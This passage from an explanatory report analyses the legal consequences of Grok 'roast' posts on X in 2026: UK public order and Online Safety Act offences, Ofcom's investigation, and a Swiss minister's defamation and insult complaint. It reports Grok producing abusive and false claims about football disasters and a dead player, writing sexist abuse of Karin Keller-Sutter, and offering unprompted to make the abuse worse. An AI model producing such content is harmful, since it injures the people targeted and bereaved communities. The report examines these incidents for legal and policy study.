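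The best defence of the post is probably that it was banter. Ofcom tells platforms to take humour into account, even bad humour, and warns that they will struggle to tell friendly mockery from illegal abuse when nobody has complained. But Liverpool had complained, and a public post could easily reach the many Hillsborough survivors and bereaved relatives who support the club. If the post was user-generated content, X probably had reasonable grounds to infer a section 5 offence. The same goes for the post about Munich, though less of its wording is known. The post about Diogo Jota is also a strong candidate for a section 5 offence, because it accused a man who had died eight months earlier of murdering his brother.

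The false claims might also fall under the Online Safety Act, which made it an offence to send information that the sender knows to be false, with the intention of causing "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to its likely audience and without a reasonable excuse. The offence best fits the Jota post, since the user had supplied the accusation by calling Jota a "brother killer", but a prosecutor would still have to show that the user knew it was false and meant to do more than annoy people. It fits the Hillsborough post badly, because Grok may have made the false claim without the user expecting it.

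### Ibrox and the law in Scotland

Section 5 isn't part of Scots law. A Scottish prosecutor considering the post about Rangers would probably look at section 38 of the Criminal Justice and Licensing (Scotland) Act 2010, which covers threatening or abusive behaviour likely to cause a reasonable person "fear or alarm". Ofcom considers section 38 the broadest of the priority offences on threatening behaviour. Recklessness is also generally easier to prove in Scotland, where it usually depends on what a reasonable person would have realised, than in the rest of the UK, where it usually depends on what the defendant actually realised.

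Even so, section 38 fits the Ibrox post poorly. Distress alone isn't enough for an offence, and a taunt about people who died in 1971 is likely to upset a Rangers supporter but unlikely to frighten one. Ofcom accepts that abuse is less likely than a threat to cause fear or alarm. Someone in Glasgow who requested the post might therefore be harder to prosecute than someone in Liverpool who made a similar request.

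Scotland once had a criminal law specifically about offensive behaviour at football, which the Scottish Parliament passed in 2011 and repealed in 2018.

The border between England and Scotland makes little difference to X's duties. Under section 59, a platform must ignore where anyone was when deciding whether content amounts to an offence. Ofcom gives the example of a post that amounts to a Scottish offence even though the poster, the provider and the reader are all in England. The reverse must also be true, so X would have to consider section 5 for the Ibrox post even if everyone involved was in Glasgow.

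### The posts about Islam and Hinduism

In England and Wales, the law on stirring up hatred protects religious groups much less than racial ones, as the table shows. Yet Grok's defence of the Hillsborough post implied that abuse about religion is more likely to be illegal.

| Offence | Type of words | Required intent or effect | Protected characteristic needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirring up racial hatred, England and Wales | Threatening, abusive or insulting | Intended or likely to stir up racial hatred | Yes |
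| Stirring up religious hatred, England and Wales | Threatening only | Intended to stir up religious hatred | Yes |
| Section 5, England and Wales | Threatening or abusive | Likely to cause harassment, alarm or distress | No |
| Section 38, Scotland | Threatening or abusive | Likely to cause a reasonable person fear or alarm | No |

Section 29J of the Public Order Act narrows the religious offence further by protecting "antipathy, dislike, ridicule, insult or abuse" directed at religions or at their followers' beliefs and practices. Profanities about Islam or Hinduism are therefore not the offence of stirring up religious hatred. Section 29J doesn't protect abuse of Muslims or Hindus as people, but such abuse counts as stirring up religious hatred only if it is threatening and meant to do so.

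The racial offence is easier to commit, and Harris described the posts as containing "racist vitriol". The courts treat Jews and Sikhs as racial groups, but Muslims and Hindus generally come under religion. The racial offence could still apply if, for example, Grok abused Hindus for being Indian or Muslims for being immigrants, since race in this law includes nationality and ethnic origin. Ofcom says the words must also be capable of inciting hatred in others, not just ridicule or dislike, so a post can be racist without meeting this standard. Sky News did not publish the posts, so it is impossible to say whether any of them met it.

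Scotland's 2021 hate crime law goes further than English law by covering abusive words about religious groups as well as threats. A prosecutor there would still have to prove that someone intended to stir up hatred, which is difficult when the user asked for a joke.

Section 5 could also apply to the religious posts, because section 29J limits only the stirring-up offences. Ofcom considers distress far more likely when a post expresses hatred based on a protected characteristic. But it warns that judgements about religious content are "particularly difficult", since mocking a doctrine can be part of a legitimate argument. Slurs against worshippers are much harder to defend as argument.

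From what is publicly known, the football posts have a clearer legal problem than the religious ones, which is nearly the reverse of what Grok's defence implied. This is partly because reporters described the football posts in more detail, and the texts of the religious posts could change the comparison.

### What Ofcom did by December 2026

Ofcom is not known to have opened a case about the roasts. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks regulation, lists five steps in Ofcom's dealings with X between January and October, and none concerns the posts. Ofcom's page on the Grok investigation doesn't mention them either. Ofcom may have raised the posts with X privately, or seen little point in a new case when X had deleted the reported posts and a broader investigation was already open.

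However, Ofcom had announced a "behavioural audit" of X and Grok on 17 February, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom managed. The audit was to run through February and March, so the researchers may have been using X during the week when the roasts spread. The page on the investigation has no results from the audit, and it is unclear whether the researchers asked Grok for any roasts.

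In May, Ofcom accepted promises from X about illegal hate and terrorist content. X promised to take no more than 24 hours on average to review content that people report through its UK tool, and to review at least 85% of it within 48 hours. It also promised to send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year (Ofcom, 2026). The promises came out of a programme that Ofcom began in December 2025 to check how large platforms handle reported hate and terrorist content. They are separate from the Grok case, according to *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026).

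These targets would have made little difference to the roasts. Within about a day, X had deleted the posts the clubs complained about, so it was already working at roughly the promised speed. A report about Hillsborough might not have counted as a report of hate content. The targets also concern how quickly X reviews reports, so X could meet both and still leave illegal posts up.

Ofcom reached a similar finding on 14 October, when it announced that X had met the targets in its first quarterly report but that concerns remained about how X handled illegal hate and terrorist content. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) described these as serious concerns about how effectively X removed such material. In May, Iman Atta, the director of Tell MAMA, which records anti-Muslim abuse, had said that the test was "not what is promised, but what is delivered".

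On the same day, Ofcom narrowed the Grok investigation. It had found that, under certain conditions, users who had not proved they were adults could still see pornography on X. X fixed this at once, and Ofcom stopped pursuing the parts of the case about protecting children without making findings on them, though it could return to them. The News International described new restrictions on Grok, but Ofcom says the pornography problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that had prompted the case.

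In early December, Ofcom said it was still gathering evidence on whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken the law. The News International had gone further, reporting that the investigation was entering a phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds, it will issue a provisional notice and let X respond before reaching a final decision. It had announced no such notice, and it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

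The duties Ofcom is still investigating apply to text as well as images, but the evidence it describes concerns intimate images and child abuse material, so it could fine X without considering the roasts. It would probably still have to decide whether a public reply from Grok is user-generated content, and the same reasoning would apply to abusive text.

Parliament could settle that question without waiting for Ofcom. It could bring Grok's posts clearly within the Act by amending section 55 so that a bot counts as a user even when the platform controls it. In December 2025 Ofcom said that any change to its powers was a matter for government and Parliament, and that it was supporting the government in considering possible changes. Ofcom's June 2026 guidance still applied the Act's original rule on whose state of mind counts for a bot, so Parliament had apparently not changed that rule in the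 three months after the roasts.

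## The Swiss finance minister's criminal complaint, from 10 March

Karin Keller-Sutter, Switzerland's finance minister, is one of the seven members of the Federal Council, the country's government, and held its rotating presidency in 2025. On 10 March 2026, an X user asked Grok to roast her. Within two weeks she had filed a criminal complaint, asking prosecutors to look at X as well as the user.

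### The request and the reply

Writing in German, the user called her "Federal Councillor KKS, my favourite chick" and urged Grok to attack her in crude street language, according to The Next Web's *A former Swiss president just filed criminal charges over AI-generated abuse* (2026). Grok responded with sexist abuse. It swore about her and her work, and ended by offering to go further or to roast somebody else, Hirt and Luthi report in *Swiss finance minister sues for defamation over Grok-created post*.

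The user introduced the sexism and Grok adopted it, much as it had adopted the accusation against Diogo Jota. But the user's request, as reported, didn't ask for the offer at the end of Grok's reply. Chatbots often end an answer by suggesting a next step, so the offer probably reflected a general tendency of the model. Musk had advised people to keep pushing Grok for something worse, but here Grok offered it before the user asked, which weakens the argument that Grok is merely a tool.

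It is less clear how the text reached X. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1437*, an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, describes "publicly visible" output, which would fit a public reply from the @grok account. But Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister files digital abuse complaint against AI chatbot Grok* reports that the user shared the text on X after Grok wrote it. Hirt and Luthi also write that the user published it, and the ministry's spokesperson told them that he had deleted both his chat and the Grok post by 12 March. People on X can normally delete only their own posts, which suggests that he shared it himself. The Next Web reports that the abuse appeared on Keller-Sutter's own feed, which the other reports don't mention.

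How the text was posted affects who is to blame. If he copied it from a private chat, he had read it and chose to publish it. If the @grok account posted it automatically, he had asked for abuse without seeing the exact words, and the company's software published them.

### What the date shows

Two days after Harris reported that X was investigating, and a day after Fernández's assurance to MPs, Grok wrote a vulgar roast of a named politician and offered to write a worse one. Any changes X had made by then had not prevented this.

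That is only one request, though, and it doesn't show how many others Grok refused. A filter for the English word "vulgar" could easily have missed German slang. If the text came from a private chat, X might already have tightened the @grok account without changing private chats. Two days is also a short time to find and fix a cause.

The date may matter more to prosecutors, because by 10 March X could no longer plausibly claim that it didn't know what roast requests could produce. Fernández had acknowledged some of the results in Parliament the day before.

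### The complaint and the investigation

The Next Web dates the complaint to 20 March, but the Bern attorney-general's office told Bloomberg it was 24 March. Perhaps Keller-Sutter's side sent it on the 20th and the office registered it on the 24th. Both dates are well within the three months that Swiss law allows, which start only when the injured person learns who the suspect is.

The newspaper Tages-Anzeiger broke the story, and other outlets followed on 1 April. Later that month, the Bern public prosecutor's office confirmed that it had opened an investigation for insult and defamation, according to Swissinfo's *Criminal investigation launched after Swiss minister’s chatbot misogyny complaint*. About a week later, Keller-Sutter made her first public comments on the case, telling the broadcaster SRF that it was "of criminal relevance". In Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister fights for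 ‘decency’ against Grok*, she adds that if the mainstream now means having "no more decency", she is fighting for the opposite.

As of early December 2026, the German- and French-language Swiss press is not known to have reported a charge, a penalty or a dismissal. Swiss criminal investigations are not public, so it is unclear how much the prosecutors have done since April.

The ministry had only the user's screen name when it filed, so Keller-Sutter directed the complaint against "persons unknown", and early reports described him as unidentified. By 1 April he had spoken to Tages-Anzeiger, and by mid-April Swissinfo was calling him a Swiss pensioner. Keller-Sutter's spokesperson told Swissinfo that prosecutors would decide whether to pursue him or others. It is not known whether they have formally made him a suspect.

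He told Tages-Anzeiger that the request was a "harmless technical exercise" to see what Grok could do. That is a poor answer to the complaint, because he could have run the same test on an invented person in a private chat and kept the result to himself. He may have been sincere, though, and a court could take that into account in sentencing.

### Defamation and insult in Swiss law

Swiss law treats attacks on a person's honour as crimes, but prosecutors act only if the injured person complains. The *Swiss Criminal Code*, in its official English translation, has three relevant offences. Keller-Sutter's complaint concerns defamation and insult. The table also includes wilful defamation because some press coverage mentioned it.

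| Article | Offence | What the offender does | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 | Defamation | Accuses someone, in front of a third party, of dishonourable or reputation-damaging conduct, casts suspicion of it, or passes such a claim on | Monetary penalty of 180 daily units |
| 174 | Wilful defamation | Does the same while knowing the claim is untrue | Three years in prison |
| 177 | Insult | Attacks someone's honour in speech, writing, pictures, gestures or acts of aggression | Monetary penalty of 90 daily units |

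The main difference between defamation and insult is that defamation makes a claim of fact, while insult expresses a value judgement. University of Zurich's *Ehrverletzung II* (2026), a set of lecture slides on these offences, illustrates the distinction with a joke from a comic novel, in which a character compares an official to the tragic hero of Sophocles' most famous play. The hero, Oedipus, killed his father and married his mother, and the slides offer "parricide" as one reading and a common obscenity as another. Calling a man a parricide alleges something he did, which can be true or false, whereas the obscenity is mere abuse because nobody takes it literally.

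By that test, expletives about a minister are insults. A defamation charge needs an allegation about her conduct, and the published reports don't show whether Grok made one. If it did, the accused could escape punishment by proving that the allegation was true or that he had substantial grounds to believe it. A chatbot's answer to a request for abuse would hardly count as substantial grounds. The accused could also lose the right to offer that proof if he mainly wanted to accuse her of disreputable conduct and had no good reason to do so, such as the public interest.

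Swiss courts have also long held that criminal law protects a person's reputation as a decent human being, not just their professional or political reputation. The strongest part of the case against the post is therefore probably Grok's sexually abusive remarks about Keller-Sutter, and the weakest its remarks about her work.

The financial stakes for the user are small. A court sets the value of a daily unit by the offender's means, normally between 30 and 3,000 francs. Ninety units could cost a very rich person 270,000 francs, but a pensioner assessed at 30 francs would owe at most 2,700. Courts normally suspend such penalties, so a first offender who then behaves well may never pay, though the court can add a smaller fine that must be paid.

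### The three years in prison

Several reports mention prison sentences of up to three years, which would make this a much more serious case. The Next Web cites Article 174 for this and describes the complaint as a test of both defamation and "slander". But Bloomberg reports that Keller-Sutter is seeking charges of defamation and verbal abuse, which matches the prosecutors' description of the complaint as one of insult and defamation. An Article 174 charge would require proof that the offender knew a particular allegation was false, and no report of the complaint identifies such an allegation.

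Translation may have caused some of the confusion. The official English version calls Article 174 "wilful defamation", but Carter-Ruck's *International Media Law Guide* calls it "slander", which in English law usually means spoken defamation. A reader who sees "defamation and slander" in one place and "defamation and insult" in another could easily think they refer to the same two offences.

The three years in prison that Hirt and Luthi mention is the maximum penalty under Article 322bis, which covers people responsible for a publication who intentionally fail to prevent illegal material from appearing. If the author's offence carries a lighter penalty, the person responsible for publication faces that lighter penalty too. Defamation and insult carry only monetary penalties, so nobody at X would face prison either for the offences known to be under investigation.

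Ars Technica also writes that retracting an insult reduces the risk of a fine. The Code provides that benefit for retracting a defamatory allegation, but not an insult. Deleting a post is also different from admitting that it was wrong.

### The user, the people at X, or nobody

Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister sues ‘misogynistic’ Grok* reports that Monika Simmler, a professor of criminal law at the University of St Gallen, sees a good chance of prosecuting users who write such prompts, even if they later delete the posts. World Radio Switzerland's *Karin Keller-Sutter looks to sue Grok* reports that there is no clear case law and that a St Gallen professor, presumably Simmler, considers the user the most likely to face prosecution. The two reports therefore probably reflect one expert's opinion.

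Her view makes sense. Swiss law punishes anyone who incites another person to commit an offence, but Grok isn't a person and can't commit one, so prosecutors would more naturally treat the user as the offender and Grok as his instrument. He chose the target, the crude language and the sexual tone. He could say that he didn't choose the words, but if he shared the result himself, he approved them.

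The case against people at X is harder to make. Keller-Sutter asked prosecutors to examine whether those responsible at the company had made Grok available knowing, or even intending, that people could use it to commit offences, or whether they had violated a duty of care. She filed the complaint partly to establish whether social media companies and their operators can be criminally liable alongside the individuals who write the posts, Swissinfo reported. X did not respond to requests for comment from Hirt and Luthi, Bloomberg or Swissinfo.

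Knowing that people could use a product to commit an offence is too weak a test, since the makers of telephones and spray paint would also meet it. Prosecutors would need to come closer to showing that X knew Grok was regularly writing criminal insults and let it continue. The events of 8 and 9 March help to show this. Musk's enthusiasm for vulgar roasts may help to show intent, although he recommended them as party jokes, and a vulgar joke isn't a crime everywhere.

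A case based on a breach of a duty of care faces a different obstacle, because defamation and insult are crimes only when someone commits them wilfully. Carelessness in building Grok's safeguards would not be enough for either. Negligently failing to prevent an illegal publication is an offence punishable by a fine, but that offence is part of a set of media rules that could protect X.

Under Article 28, when someone commits an offence by publishing in a medium, prosecutors can normally pursue only the author. If they can't identify the author or bring them to court in Switzerland, they can pursue the editor or whoever else is responsible for publication. These rules suit a newspaper much better than a chatbot, and prosecutors would first have to decide whether they apply to X. If they do, and if the user counts as the author, X may avoid prosecution because the user has been identified as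 a pensioner living in Switzerland.

Keller-Sutter can't easily drop her complaint against the user and pursue only the company. A complaint against one participant in an offence exposes all of them to prosecution, and withdrawing it against one suspect withdraws it against all.

Evidence would be another problem. Lawyers cited by Ars Technica argue that it is hard to prove that a chatbot's design caused the harm without knowing how the company trained it, which AI companies rarely disclose. X could also blame users, as it did during the image scandal, when it said that those who made illegal requests were responsible.

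It may also be that nobody is liable. The user can say that a machine wrote the abuse, and X's staff can say that they never saw it. Two criminal lawyers, Beck and Nussbaum (2026), had raised this problem in February in *KI ohne Verantwortung?*, a German legal journal article about Grok's sexualised images. They argue that the images point to more than individual misconduct, because one platform combined the power to generate content, spread it and design the system. This, they say, raises the question of how far criminal law reaches private operators, including Musk as the central decision-maker. Responsibility is divided in much the same way when a user requests an insult.

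The case could also end in more ordinary ways. Swiss authorities must refrain from prosecuting if the offender's culpability and the consequences of the offence are both negligible. A prosecutor could well decide that they are, since the man is a pensioner who deleted his post within two days, though a public sexual insult to a minister may not seem negligible. The prosecutor could instead punish him by penalty order, a written decision without a trial, as happens in most minor criminal cases in Switzerland. If he accepted the order, no court would consider X's role.

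For this reason, The Next Web's suggestion that the case could set the first binding precedent on platforms' liability for AI speech seems optimistic. The outlet writes that no AI defamation case anywhere has reached a final judgment, but it mentions that a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI over ChatGPT's false claims about a radio host. In another American case, Meta settled with the activist Robby Starbuck after its AI falsely linked him to the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Both were civil cases about false statements of fact, so they offer little guidance on a crude insult that a user requested.

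### The free-speech objection

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech, an American think tank based at Vanderbilt University, made the free-speech case against the complaint. He told Von Wyl that free speech covers "offensive, shocking or disturbing" statements as well as inoffensive ones, and that this protection matters most for political speech, "including speech about politicians". He said that society need not endorse such speech, but that protecting it is fundamental to the health of democracies. He added that whether Swiss law protected this post would depend on its contents.

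He sees Keller-Sutter's complaint as part of a trend of politicians in democracies distrusting AI and calling for tighter rules on it. He pointed to India, whose government confronted Google after its AI suggested that some experts considered Narendra Modi's policies "fascist"; to Turkey's restrictions on Grok; and to Poland, where Prime Minister Donald Tusk has pushed back against Grok's posts. If a politician can prosecute someone for asking a chatbot to be rude, other users may avoid asking it for legitimate satire, and companies may make their chatbots refuse any harsh question about people in power.

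This argument has support in Europe as well as in the United States. The European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind Switzerland, has held since 1976 that free expression extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". It has also held that politicians must tolerate more criticism than private citizens. But it gives much less protection to gratuitous personal abuse, which is how the ministry describes the post.

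The finance ministry told Bloomberg that the case had nothing to do with protected speech or political debate and was "solely about a blatant denigration of a woman". Swissinfo, citing the newspaper NZZ am Sonntag, also quoted a spokesperson as saying that vulgar insults fall outside freedom of expression and "are a punishable crime in Switzerland". Pointing out that such insults are a crime is a weak reply to Calvet-Bademunt, because he was asking what the law should punish, and Turkey's government could say the same about its own law.

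The ministry's claim about the content is stronger. The published part of the request singles Keller-Sutter out as a woman and doesn't concern taxes, banks or anything else she has done in office. A vulgar roast of a male minister's budget would still contribute something to a political argument, whereas a sexual insult to a female minister does not. The word "solely" may be slightly too strong, since Grok also swore about her work.

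Free speech is also a reason to act against such abuse, which can narrow the range of people who speak by driving some out of politics. Simone Eymann of the Public Discourse Foundation, a Swiss group that works on online hate, told Swissinfo that victims sometimes withdraw from public life. Swissinfo also cites a study by the Technical University of Munich and the organisation HateAid, in which nearly one in four of the affected politically engaged women in Germany had considered giving up their work. That risk is a good reason for X to remove such posts quickly, but it doesn't by itself show that a criminal conviction is the right remedy for one post that was online for two days at most.

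Keller-Sutter had left herself open to criticism in early 2025, when she praised a speech in Munich by the American vice-president, JD Vance, as a "plea for direct democracy". Vance's complaints in the speech included German police operations against people accused of posting anti-feminist comments online. She soon clarified her praise, and her ministry said in April 2026 that it had applied to only part of the speech.

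Many people might accept limits on a chatbot that they would reject for a person. Swissinfo reports that in the Future of Free Speech Index, a survey by Calvet-Bademunt's own think tank, 61% of Americans thought free expression should include insults to the US flag. Only a minority thought AI models should be able to generate content that offends the flag or their own religion. This distinction would support stricter safeguards at xAI more than prosecuting the pensioner, whose right to be rude about a minister isn't obviously weaker because he had a chatbot write the insult.
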